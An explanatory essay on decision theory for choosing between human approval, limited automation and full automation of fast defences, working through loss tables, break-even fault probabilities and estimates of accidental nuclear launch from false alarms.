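# Decision rules for automating a defence when one's own system could cause the worst loss

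## The choice to automate under threat and the terms needed to compare rules

A decision rule is a method for choosing between options when their results depend on facts the chooser does not yet know. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have proposed several, and their recommendations differ most where one option carries a small chance of disaster. Defence against fast attacks can involve such a choice. If a person must approve every response, the defender may lose to an adversary that acts faster than people can. Letting a machine respond alone removes that weakness, but the machine may, in rare cases, do its owner more harm than the adversary would have done.

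The first danger is clearest in computer networks. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, writing as MalwareTech (2026), recounts the spread of the SQL Slammer worm in 2003. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every machine it could infect in under ten minutes. At that rate, an operator who takes one minute to read an alert and approve a countermeasure faces about 130 times as many infected machines as at the start. After two minutes there are more than 17,000 times as many, if the worm has not yet run out of machines to infect.

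An intercontinental missile burns its motors for about three minutes, coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, and comes down through the atmosphere in about 30 seconds, according to the physicist Frederick Lamb (2026) in *The Golden Dome Proposal*. If the defender wants to hit it while the motors still burn, even an automatic system could not fire at a solid-fuel rocket until 45 seconds after its boost began, estimates *The "Golden Dome"*, an abstract for a 2026 physics meeting. The system would usually need another 30 seconds or more to tell whether the rocket was an attacking missile. With 30 seconds for assessment, the defender would in theory need 4,000 interceptors in orbit to stop a single missile and 40,000 to stop ten. Allowing more time for assessment would require substantially more interceptors.

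Golden Dome, the missile shield the United States is developing, has to work within limits like these. The general in charge said in September 2026 that people could approve everything in peacetime, and that the system could become more automated as a threat sped up. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who want the programme to succeed, expect in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (2026) that matching interceptors to missiles will take seconds, "with no time for a human decision on each shot".

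An automated defence can itself cause serious losses. Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), notes that defenders act on the live systems they are trying to protect, so a patch can take down the staff's remote access and a firewall rule can stop a business from working. He adds that some board members would see little difference between an attack that knocks out a company's computers and a botched defence that does the same, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Chismon therefore wants a person to weigh each action and answer for it, whereas a Pentagon memo of January 2026 treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than using imperfect AI.

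### Options and states

Under human approval, a person must authorise each response before the system carries it out. Under full automation, the system responds without waiting for a person. Under limited automation, the system acts alone within set bounds, for instance by cutting one laptop off the network for an hour, and must ask a person before doing anything larger or harder to undo.

Military writers usually classify automated systems by the human's role. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describes a human as "in the loop" if the machine stops and waits for approval, "on the loop" if it continues unless a supervisor halts it, and "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene. Having a supervisor on the loop does not in itself make the automation limited, because an off switch changes little if the system acts much faster than the supervisor can react. The relevant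 quantity is what Scharre calls damage potential, the harm a failing system can do before someone corrects it, which grows with the system's speed, reach and ammunition stock and with the hazard of the task.

Two anti-radar weapons show how much the bounds matter. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and the operator has to launch it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy, a munition that can circle for more than two and a half hours, searches a wide area and dives on a radar it finds there. If both had the same seeker, with a defect that made it mistake friendly equipment for the enemy's, the HARM could make that mistake only if something friendly lay in its narrow field of view during its short flight, while the Harpy could make it anywhere in a whole region for hours. Network defenders face the same question about scripts and AI agents. *One does not simply defend agentically*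 (2026), the NCSC post in which Chismon made the case for caution, offers a framework for answering it. As Martin summarises it, defenders should judge a proposed automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

How well each option does depends on two things the defender cannot know in advance. One is whether a fast attack comes, meaning an attack that does its damage before human approval can arrive. The letter q stands for its probability over some period, say a year. The other is whether the defender's own automated system suffers a catastrophic fault, a failure that causes very large harm. The letter p stands for the probability of that. Together they give four states of the world:

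1. no fast attack, and a sound system;
2. a fast attack, and a sound system;
3. no fast attack, and a catastrophic fault;
4. both a fast attack and a catastrophic fault.

A state must not depend on which option the defender picks, or the columns of a table would not be comparable. So "catastrophic fault" here means that the defect exists and that the conditions that trigger it arise during the year. In state 3, the system may report an attack when there is none, as in the false nuclear alarms of the Cold War. The resulting harm depends on what the defender has let the system do alone.

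### The two loss tables

A loss table has a row for each option and a column for each state. Each cell gives the loss from that option in that state. In the first table, the attack is serious and the fault is far worse.

**Table 1**

| Option | State 1: no attack, sound | State 2: attack, sound | State 3: no attack, fault | State 4: attack and fault |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human approval | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
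| Limited automation | 2 | 40 | 300 | 300 |
| Full automation | 0 | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In the second, both dangers are catastrophic, and the defender has only the two extreme options.

**Table 2**

| Option | State 1: no attack, sound | State 2: attack, sound | State 3: no attack, fault | State 4: attack and fault |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human approval | 0 | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Full automation | 0 | 10 | 7,000 | 9,000 |

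The numbers are made up for illustration, and their units are arbitrary. Later sections apply each rule to these same two tables, so any difference in the advice comes from the rule.

In the human-approval rows of Table 1, the loss changes only with the attack, because a faulty system cannot respond without a person's approval. Full automation prevents nearly all the loss from an attack but leaves the defender exposed to the fault. Limited automation carries a loss of 2 even in a quiet year, because the bounds and the handover to people need upkeep. It reduces the loss from an attack to 40, and the bounds limit the loss from a fault to 300. The fault is so damaging under full automation partly because a software flaw is repeated in every copy of the system. By contrast, Scharre observes, thousands of people are most unlikely to make the same mistake in exactly the same way.

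Two of the entries are open to dispute. One is the zero for human approval in state 3, which keeps the arithmetic simple but would realistically be a small positive number. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery misclassified a British Tornado aircraft as a missile. The battery could not fire without human approval, and the operator approved. Nine days later another Patriot, set to an automatic mode that its operators had not understood or had forgotten, launched at a missile that did not exist and hit an American F/A-18. In Scharre's reading, the people in these cases did not prevent the errors, but they did halt the system afterwards, which kept single errors from multiplying.

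The 100 can also be challenged as too high. MalwareTech argues that self-spreading attacks are decades old (the Morris worm infected about a tenth of the internet within a day in 1988) and that preventing even the fastest of them doesn't require AI. If that is right, a defender who prepares well can keep human approval and still lose much less than 100 in state 2. This objection applies more to the size of the loss than to q. The three options also leave out preparation, which a defender can combine with any of them.

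### Dominance

Before choosing a decision rule, a defender should check whether any option dominates another. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) gives the standard definition of dominance in terms of welfare. In terms of loss, option d dominates option c if L(d, s) ≤ L(c, s) in every state s and L(d, s) < L(c, s) in at least one, where L(c, s) is the loss from option c in state s. Almost everyone who works on decisions agrees that a chooser should discard a dominated option, provided that identifying it takes no time or other resources.

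Neither table has a dominated option. In Table 1, full automation has the smallest loss in state 2 and human approval has the smallest in states 3 and 4, so no option dominates either of them. Limited automation is not the best option in any state, but it is also undominated, because its loss is smaller than that of human approval in state 2 (40 against 100) and smaller than that of full automation in states 3 and 4 (300 against 10,000). In Table 2, full automation is best in state 2 and human approval is best in states 3 and 4. Hard choices normally have no single best option. The statistician Thomas Ferguson, whom Dominitz and Manski quote, called situations with a single best rule "rare and uninteresting".

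But the result depends on keeping all four states in Table 1. Someone who assumes the machine is sound would drop states 3 and 4, and full automation would then dominate both alternatives. Someone who assumes no fast attack will come would drop states 2 and 4, and human approval would then dominate both. Each could think the table settles the matter. Dominitz and Manski warn that leaving out realistic states makes some options look dominated when they are not.

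### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The tables give losses but no probabilities. Which rules the defender can use depends on how much the defender knows about p and q. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, traces the terms for degrees of such knowledge to the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. In 1921, Knight reserved "risk" for quantities that people can measure and "uncertainty" for what they cannot. Keynes wrote that roulette is not uncertain in this sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is only moderately so. He called the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead uncertain because he saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability for them.

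Sunstein separates four conditions, each with a counterpart in the defender's problem. Under risk, the defender can put a figure on p, such as 1 in 10,000 a year, and back it with evidence. Under bounded uncertainty, the evidence supports only a range, such as 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. Under pure Knightian uncertainty, the defender can list the four states but cannot assign probabilities to them. Under ignorance, the list of states is incomplete. Bounded uncertainty has no sharp boundary with risk or with pure uncertainty. A probability known to lie between 1.99% and 2% is risk for practical purposes, while one known only to lie between 1% and 99% is close to no knowledge.

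"Deep uncertainty" is now the usual name for the harder end of this scale. Dominitz and Manski treat it as a synonym for Knightian uncertainty. These sections use it slightly more broadly, to mean that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the models that link actions to outcomes. The definition includes disagreement because decisions in a government or a company usually involve people with different views. A vendor and a safety engineer may each be confident of a value for p, and their values may differ a thousandfold. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, calls this pattern "dueling certitudes" and attributes it to assumptions stronger than their holders can defend. Weaker assumptions usually yield bounds rather than a single value, and many researchers dislike reporting bounds.

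Even a long record without faults may support only a loose bound on p. Suppose an automated defence has run for 1,000 days without a catastrophic fault. If the chance of a fault is the same each day and independent of other days, that record supports 95% confidence that the daily chance is below about 0.3%. At 0.3% a day, the probability of at least one fault within a year would still be about two in three. The assumption of a constant daily chance is also doubtful, because 1,000 quiet days are poor evidence of how the system would behave on the first day of a war.

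Ignorance is worse, because a loss table cannot include a possibility that nobody has thought of. Scharre recounts that eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. He notes that the designers knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there. Nobody drawing up a loss table before the flight would have included a column for this failure.

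A defender still has to choose. Keynes noted that the need to act compels practical people to behave as though they had properly calculated the probabilities. Keeping human approval while waiting for better figures is also a choice, and in Table 1 it leads to a loss of 100 if the attack comes first.

### An opponent who chooses and a machine that does not

The unknowns p and q have different origins. q depends on an adversary, who decides whether to attack partly by looking at the defence. If the adversary learns that every response waits several minutes for a signature, a fast attack becomes more attractive, so q is likely to be higher under human approval than under automation. The decision theorists' term "states of nature" therefore suits earthquakes better than opponents, who react to the defence. Past attack frequencies are also a weak guide, since they describe adversaries with older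 tools. The NCSC said in its December 2026 statement, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

A faulty machine's failures come from complexity and exposure, not from any intent to hurt its owner or study of the owner's weak points. Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that accidents in complex systems with little slack are rare in any given hour but inevitable in the long run, at a rate designers often cannot predict. The Patriot record shows why, with enough exposure, a small chance of failure per decision does not guarantee a small p over a year. With 60 batteries deployed and coalition aircraft flying 41,000 sorties, the batteries had millions of chances to misread a friendly aircraft, so even a minute probability per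 encounter could produce a shoot-down. Friendly aircraft were the victims in two of the Patriots' 11 engagements.

The defender can test its own machine, though not the adversary's intentions. But testing a defence is harder than testing an attack. Martin reports Chismon's explanation that an attacker gets a clear signal when the exploit works or the malware "calls home", whereas defensive work often has no clear state of success to check an automated system against.

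The two uncertainties can also be correlated. An adversary may set off the fault that a system's owner fears by feeding the system false data or exploiting its predictable behaviour. If attack and fault were independent, the chance of state 4 would be p times q, or one in ten thousand if each is one in a hundred. An adversary able to trigger the fault at will could raise that chance to as much as one in a hundred without any change in p or q.

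## Expected value and the break-even chance of a catastrophic fault

An option's expected loss is the average of its possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. For option c, it is the sum of P(s) × L(c, s) over all states s, where P(s) is the probability of s. The expected-value rule picks the option with the smallest expected loss. Dominance could not eliminate any option in either table, but this rule can rank them all once the defender supplies p and q.

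The rule uses the sizes of the differences between losses as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. Two sets of numbers rank the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella has the better average under one and leaving it at home has the better average under the other. The entries in Table 1 are therefore judgements about how much worse one loss is than another. A defender who puts a successful attack at 100 and a fault at 10,000 regards the attack as being as bad as a 1% chance of the fault. One who would rather suffer the attack than run that chance has to enter a number above 10,000 for the fault.

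### Two arguments for the rule

The older argument is that if a defender faces the same choice many times, the law of large numbers makes the average loss very likely to end up close to the expected loss. This applies to a company whose software isolates suspect laptops thousands of times a year, but not to the catastrophic fault. If p is 0.1% a year, the expected loss from the fault under full automation is 10 a year, but no defender will be around long enough for the average to settle near that figure. Over ten years, there is a 99% chance that the fault causes no loss, and otherwise the loss averages at least 1,000 a year.

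The argument also assumes that the trials are independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but copies of one program are not independent. In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson discusses a broader version of the argument, which holds that even cautious people should maximise expected value in nearly all practical cases because each decision is one in a very long sequence. But *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* describes a case in which someone who keeps maximising expected value is practically certain to finish with nothing.

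The statistician Leonard Savage gave an argument in 1954 that needs no repetition. Savage started from a person's preferences between options and listed conditions that a rational person's preferences should meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out six axioms, which come to this in plain terms:

1. The person can rank any two options, and anyone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c.
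2. States in which two options have the same result make no difference to the choice between them (the "sure-thing principle").
3. The ranking of outcomes does not depend on the state in which they occur.
4. Which of two events the person would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.
5. The person is not indifferent between all options.
6. If the person prefers one option to another, it is possible to divide the states so finely that changing the outcome in any one part, even to something terrible, leaves the preference as it was.

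Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms chooses as if they assigned a definite probability to every event and a numerical value to every outcome, and maximised expected value. The theorem derives the probabilities from the person's preferences, so it covers events that happen once or never.

Table 1 gives a simple case of the sure-thing principle. Human approval and full automation both lose 0 in state 1, and if both lost 50 there instead, the defender's preference between them should stay the same. A cautious defender is more likely to object to the sixth axiom, which rules out treating an outcome as so bad that even the smallest chance of it is unacceptable. Many people say they would never risk their life for $10, but the encyclopedia argues, about a closely related axiom, that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

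Savage's theorem requires a person to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including options that nobody could ever have. The psychologists Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes objected that one such option would bring everyone total bliss even in states where a meteor wipes out the human race.

### The thresholds in Table 1

Take p and q to be independent. Human approval loses 100 whenever a fast attack comes, so its expected loss is 100q. Full automation loses 10 if an attack comes and the system is sound, which has probability q(1 − p), and 10,000 if there is a fault. Its expected loss is

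10q(1 − p) + 10,000p.

This is smaller than 100q when

p < 90q / (10,000 − 10q).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If q is 0.3, it equals 27/9,997, or about 0.27%. Full automation has the smaller expected loss if the chance of a catastrophic fault is below that value, and human approval does if it is above.

Limited automation loses 2 in a quiet year, 40 in an attack with a sound system and 300 in a fault, so its expected loss is (1 − p)(2 + 38q) + 300p. At q = 0.3 the three expected losses are:

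- human approval: 30
- limited automation: 13.4 + 286.6p
- full automation: 3 + 9,997p

Full automation is best while p is below about 0.11%. Limited automation is best from there up to about 5.8%, and human approval is best above that. The break-even point of 0.27% between the two extreme options falls well inside the range where limited automation beats both, so a defender who compares only the extremes will miss the best choice on either side of it. The ranges shift with q:

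| Chance of a fast attack (q) | Full automation best | Limited automation best | Human approval best |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1% | p below 0.009% | never | p above 0.009% |
| 10% | p below 0.05% | 0.05% to 1.4% | p above 1.4% |
| 30% | p below 0.11% | 0.11% to 5.8% | p above 5.8% |
| 60% | p below 0.19% | 0.19% to 12.8% | p above 12.8% |

At q = 1%, limited automation never wins because its upkeep costs more than it saves.

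The assumption of independence matters little here, since a fault under full automation causes a loss of 10,000 whether or not an attack occurs at the same time. Even if every fault coincided with an attack, the break-even point between the two extremes would round to 0.27%. Deterrence also matters little. If full automation deterred every attack while human approval left q at 0.3, the break-even point would rise only to 0.30%, because full automation already prevents nine-tenths of the loss from an attack.

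In Table 2 the expected loss is 8,000q under human approval and 10q(1 − p) + 7,000p(1 − q) + 9,000pq under full automation. The break-even value of p is 7,990q / (7,000 + 1,990q), which is about 32% at q = 0.3. It would fall to about 27% if every fault came with an attack, so correlation has more effect here. When the two catastrophes are of similar size, the choice depends roughly on which is more likely. With q at 30% and p at 1% in both tables, the rule favours human approval over full automation in Table 1 and the reverse in Table 2, because the losses differ.

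### A fault that nobody has seen

At q = 0.3, a fast attack happens about every three years. Full automation saves 90 each time, or 27 a year on average. A fault that causes a loss of 10,000 once in about 370 years also averages 27 a year. The loss from the fault is about 111 times the saving from one attack, so the fault can be about 111 times as rare as the attack and still cancel the saving.

This makes the rule hard to follow in practice, because experience will usually make full automation look better than it is. A defender who automates fully with p exactly at the break-even point has about a 97% chance of getting through ten years without a fault, and the system will probably stop several attacks in that time. Everyone involved will then have seen the benefit without the loss, although the two are equal on average.

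A defender also cannot wait for the operating record to show whether p is low enough. For 95% confidence that the annual p is below 0.27%, the system would have to run for about 1,100 years without a fault. Ruling out the values at which limited automation beats full automation would take about 2,800 fault-free years. Running many copies at once would help less than their number suggests, because they share the same flaws. Any claim that p is 0.01% therefore relies on analysis, such as a simulation, a calculation from component failure rates, or a panel of experts.

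### When the safety analysis may be wrong

Such an analysis can itself contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the event that the argument is sound, the figure in the report is P(X | A). What a decision-maker needs is

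P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | ¬A)P(¬A).

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The overall chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a far more likely explanation than extraordinary bad luck.

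Now let a vendor claim that p is 0.01%. Taken at face value, this gives full automation an expected loss of about 4 in Table 1, against 30 for human approval. Suppose the defender sees a 10% chance that the vendor's analysis is wrong, and a 5% chance of a fault within the year if it is. Then

p = 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0051,

or about 0.5%. The expected loss from full automation rises to about 54, and human approval now beats it. Limited automation, at about 15, beats both. Some 98% of the new p comes from the chance of a flawed analysis, so a better claim from the vendor would barely help. If the vendor claimed one in a billion, p would still be 0.5%.

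Ord and colleagues collected some rough evidence on how plausible a 10% chance of error is. In one statistical model, between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, though these were largely slips of rounding and transcription. A bug in a standard Java search routine went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists. An automated defence may similarly run well until it meets an attack larger than any in its tests.

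Physics provides the most detailed example. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, one influential study put the chance that it would create a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The study's argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%, far higher than the risk the study estimated. The safety case did have a gap, because it treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed anything else. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had run for five years, but their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so the formula needs P(X | ¬A) as well as the chance of a flaw.

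That term is also the weakest part of the defender's calculation, and Ord and colleagues accept that it is the hardest to estimate. If the chance of a fault given a flawed analysis were 1% instead of 5%, p would be about 0.11%, and full automation would do much better than human approval and about as well as limited automation. The 5% figure therefore needs its own justification, such as the fault rate of earlier systems that had passed similar reviews.

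Doubt about the analyses counts mainly against full automation, because it tends to raise a very small probability but has little effect on a moderate one. The true risk may be lower than a claimed 0.01%, but there is almost no room below that figure and a great deal above it, so nearly any correction raises it. If there were a 10% chance that the estimate of q = 0.3 was worthless, the corrected q would lie between 0.27 and 0.37, and the break-even p between 0.24% and 0.33%.

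Another objection is that the argument would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, without a plausible mechanism, keeping hold of the pencil is just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel. An automated weapon or network defence has plausible mechanisms for a fault, so its owner cannot use this reply to dismiss the risk.

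A defender can lower the chance of an undetected flaw with a second, independent analysis. If it reaches the same figure and also has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%. Then p comes to about 0.06%, and full automation is the best option again. Two teams that use the same simulator are not independent. Ord and colleagues also suggest comparing a model's predictions for small, common failures with the record, and setting a "red" team to argue for the danger against a "blue" team that tries to assess it objectively.

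Expert judgement does not solve the problem. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 assessments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and found them "overwhelmingly overconfident". This overconfidence is a reason to raise the 10%, although the study did not test judgements about automated defences.

### Are the probabilities invented?

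No data support the 10% and 5% figures, and a critic may say the same of p and q. Knight thought that subjective probabilities could not remove real uncertainty. Sunstein cites the social theorist Jon Elster, who noted that one could get a political scientist to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but doubted that anyone would think of acting on the number. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue against Savage that any choice of starting probabilities is arbitrary without information, and that admitting this can be more rational than pretending otherwise. Dominitz and Manski similarly criticise statisticians who assign subjective probabilities with little credible basis.

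Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, reply that the defender cannot avoid taking a position. At q = 0.3, choosing full automation over human approval in Table 1 means acting as if p were below 0.27%, and the opposite choice means acting as if it were above. Declining to state a number only hides the position from criticism. *On rereading Savage (2021)* recalls a theorem that gives a reason to keep the implied odds consistent. If the odds break the laws of probability, the bets are not "coherent", meaning that an opponent can arrange them so that the bettor loses whatever happens. Friedman (2019), in *War and chance*, accepts that the most important uncertainties in international politics are subjective, but holds that people can still debate them.

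The reply establishes less than it seems to, because a choice shows only which side of a threshold the defender's estimate of p is on. Someone who automates may believe p is 0.2% or one in a billion. The choice shows this only if the defender is minimising expected loss. A defender who looks only at the worst case will keep human approval in Table 1 at any p above zero, so that choice implies no odds. Savage's theorem doesn't show that defenders must minimise expected loss, because it applies only to people who already accept its axioms. Savage also meant the theory for "small worlds", in which a person can think through every relevant possibility beforehand, and nobody can do that in war.

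Still, implied odds are useful for catching inconsistency. Suppose a ministry fully automates one system and refuses even limited automation for another, with the losses in Table 1 and q = 0.3 in both cases. If it is following expected value, it is treating p as below 0.11% for the first system and above 5.8% for the second. The ministry should be able to explain why it considers the second more than fifty times as likely to fail.

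### Deciding with only a range for p

A defender who has no single figure for p can use break-even analysis to work out how large p would have to be to change the decision. American regulators use this method when they cannot put a value on a rule's benefits. The White House budget office's guidance is to work out how small those benefits could be before the rule stopped being worth its cost. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, argues that the method helps most when an agency can give at least a lower or an upper bound. If a rule costs $200 million a year and its benefits are worth at least that much, the agency can proceed without knowing more.

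Suppose p is between 0.001% and 1% on the available evidence, and q is 0.3. Human approval is best only if p is above 5.8%, so the defender can rule it out without a more precise estimate of p. The same is true for any q above about 8%. But the threshold between full and limited automation, 0.11%, lies inside the range, so the defender cannot yet choose between those two. The next thing to investigate is whether p is below 0.11%, because confirming that would settle the choice. Lowering the upper end of the range from 1% to only 0.5% would change nothing.

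A wide range of estimates for p can still support a decision. Hellman, writing about nuclear deterrence, notes that estimates accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude can be useful. In Table 1, if a defender's best estimate of p is 0.8%, limited automation is still the right choice even if that estimate is wrong by a factor of seven in either direction.

Security agencies have used the break-even method when they did not know the chance of an attack. *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (LaTourrette and Willis, 2007) examined a proposal to require stricter travel documents at American land borders. With expected terrorism losses of $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, the rule would have to cut the risk by 7–13% to pay for itself. If the true losses were half as large, the required cut would double. LaTourrette and Willis stressed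 that such an analysis shows what a measure needs to achieve, but not whether it will.

The legal scholar Daniel Farber is less confident about the bounds. In *Breaking Bad?*, Farber (2014) points out that people resort to break-even analysis when they cannot estimate a quantity reliably, and he questions why they should be trusted to know its highest and lowest values. American agencies failed to anticipate that terrorists might use airliners as weapons or that a deep-water oil rig might suffer a massive blowout. Years of approving similar projects without an accident also encourage officials to treat a small risk as none, and a defender who has gone a long time without an incident could do the same.

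Farber adds that it is a mistake to ask only whether the harm will more likely than not exceed the break-even point. Expected loss depends on the average of the possible values of p, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a defender is 90% sure that p is 0.05% and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 5%. The average is about 0.55%, and at that level full automation is the worst of the three options, even though the most likely value is well below every threshold at q = 0.3.

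If p could be anything from zero to one, it could fall on either side of any threshold, and Sunstein concedes that break-even analysis cannot help. An old remedy is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, which he calls "essentially arbitrary". The tables show that the result depends on how the analyst divides the possibilities. With two possibilities, sound and faulty, p is 50% and human approval is the better choice in Table 1 at any q. For the same system, an analyst who distinguishes 99 ways to be sound and one way to fail gets a p of 1%, and limited automation is the better choice at q = 0.3.

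## Nuclear launch on warning: the two risks estimated

Nuclear planners face a version of the defender's choice, and analysts have used records of actual alarms to estimate the probabilities involved. The United States keeps 400 nuclear missiles in underground silos. If an enemy seemed to be attacking them, the president could fire them before the enemy's warheads arrived, or wait and retaliate with whatever survived. Firing early could start a nuclear war over a false alarm, but waiting could leave the country unable to retaliate properly after a real attack.

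A person approves the launch whether it comes before or after the incoming missiles hit, so firing early is not full automation. Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, as Knight-Boyle (2025) explains in *All the King's Weapons*. But a president who wants to fire before impact has minutes to decide and little evidence beyond sensor data. A launch on a false alarm corresponds to the catastrophic fault, and an attack that destroys the missiles in their silos to the fast attack.

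### Evidence and decision time

Early-warning satellites detect the hot exhaust of a missile as it launches, and radars pick up the missile itself some minutes later. Under launch on warning, leaders may decide to fire once either kind of sensor reports an attack. Under launch under attack, they wait for both. Riding out an attack means holding fire until enemy warheads have exploded. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) use these definitions in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, and their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) gives the decision times they assumed for an American president:

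| Posture | Evidence of attack | Time to decide, land-based missile | Time to decide, submarine missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | satellites or radars | about 20 minutes (15 to 25.5) | about 3 minutes (0 to 5.5) |
| Launch under attack | satellites and radars | about 15 minutes (8 to 22.5) | almost none (0 to 2.5) |
| Riding out | nuclear explosions | no deadline before impact | no deadline before impact |

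*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, includes a timeline that shows why the submarine figures are so low. A missile fired from near the coast lands after about 12 minutes. Radar confirmation takes 5.5 to 9.5 minutes, and sending and carrying out a launch order takes at least three. After the officers have conferred, the president has at most two and a half minutes to decide.

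Officials and writers use the terms "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" loosely. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave both the same definition during the Cold War, according to the National Security Archive (2019). In *Launch Under Attack* (War on the Rocks), Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp argue that "launch on warning" better describes the present American option, because even two sets of sensors can't show whether the approaching missiles carry armed warheads.

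### Two errors and the first estimates

Marsh distinguishes a Type I error, in which an attack comes and the country does not respond, from a Type II error, in which the country fires when no attack is coming. With a given set of sensors, changing the rule to make one error less likely makes the other more likely.

Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, modelled both errors together under four policies: launch on impact, launch on attack assessment, launch under attack and launch on warning. For each policy, they computed the probability of an accidental strike and the probability of being unable to respond because the command system had malfunctioned or the attack had destroyed part of the forces. They then examined how one error trades against the other as a country moves from launch on impact to an earlier launch. The comparison depends heavily on how many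 weapons would survive an attack, since launching earlier saves few weapons if most would survive anyway. The estimate of survival was also the roughest part of the model, and Paté-Cornell and Neu call it "very crude".

Marsh estimated the false-alarm risk from the records of NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. When a sensor reports a possible threat, duty officers hold a "missile display conference". If the threat still looks real, the commander calls a "threat assessment conference". The final stage is a "missile attack conference", which brings in the president. Conferences on possible threats rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983. Marsh attributes the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet tests and new criteria for calling a conference. False alarms led to two threat assessment conferences a year in 1978, 1979 and 1980, and to none in the other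 four years. No false alarm is known to have led to a missile attack conference in the United States.

Marsh took this as one serious false alarm a year. Under launch on warning, the expected wait for an accidental war could be as short as one year, if the president fired every time. For launch under attack to cause an accidental war, a false alarm on the satellites would have to overlap with one on the radars for at least the three minutes a launch takes. For land-based missiles, that means a second false alarm within 27 minutes of the first. The chance of this is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.00005, so the expected wait is about 19,500 years. For submarine missiles, the window is nine minutes and the expected wait is 58,400 years. Marsh thought the true waits would be even longer, because the calculation also counts two faults in the same kind of sensor.

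The calculation assumes that the two false alarms are independent, but the alarms of those years give reason to doubt this. In November 1979 someone left a training tape running at NORAD. According to Montoya and Kemp, the display showed 250 incoming missiles and then 2,200, along with the information needed to confirm them. In June 1980 a failed chip made screens show 200 missiles instead of 000. In each case a single fault could make it look as if several sensors agreed. Officers found the errors by calling the sensor sites, whose displays showed no launch. Carter made the general point in 1987 that redundant sensors are very unlikely to err together unless they share a way of failing, according to reading notes in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NC3 is there a ghost in the machine* (2018). If just one serious false alarm in a hundred came from a shared fault that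 nobody caught, the wait would fall from 19,500 years to about a century.

How far leaders should believe an alarm also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* revises that probability as imperfect signals arrive. Suppose a surprise attack has a 1% chance each year and serious false alarms come once a year. Then only about one alarm in a hundred is real. In a tense month with a 10% chance of attack, an alarm is slightly more likely to be real than false. Leaders are right to take alarms more seriously in a crisis, but this also makes a false alarm most dangerous then. NORAD at one time gave intelligence about the enemy's intentions the same weight as satellite or radar data, so high tension and one faulty sensor could together have produced a high-confidence warning.

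### Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's fault tree

The most detailed public estimate comes from Barrett and colleagues. They drew a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back through the combinations of events that could cause it. The accident here is an American or Russian launch in response to mistaken signs of attack. Where several events must all happen, the model multiplies their probabilities, and where any one of several routes is enough, it adds their rates. The yearly rate of accidental launch is therefore

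x = Σᵢ (xᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …),

where xᵢ is the yearly rate of one kind of false alarm and each p is the probability that one more safeguard fails.

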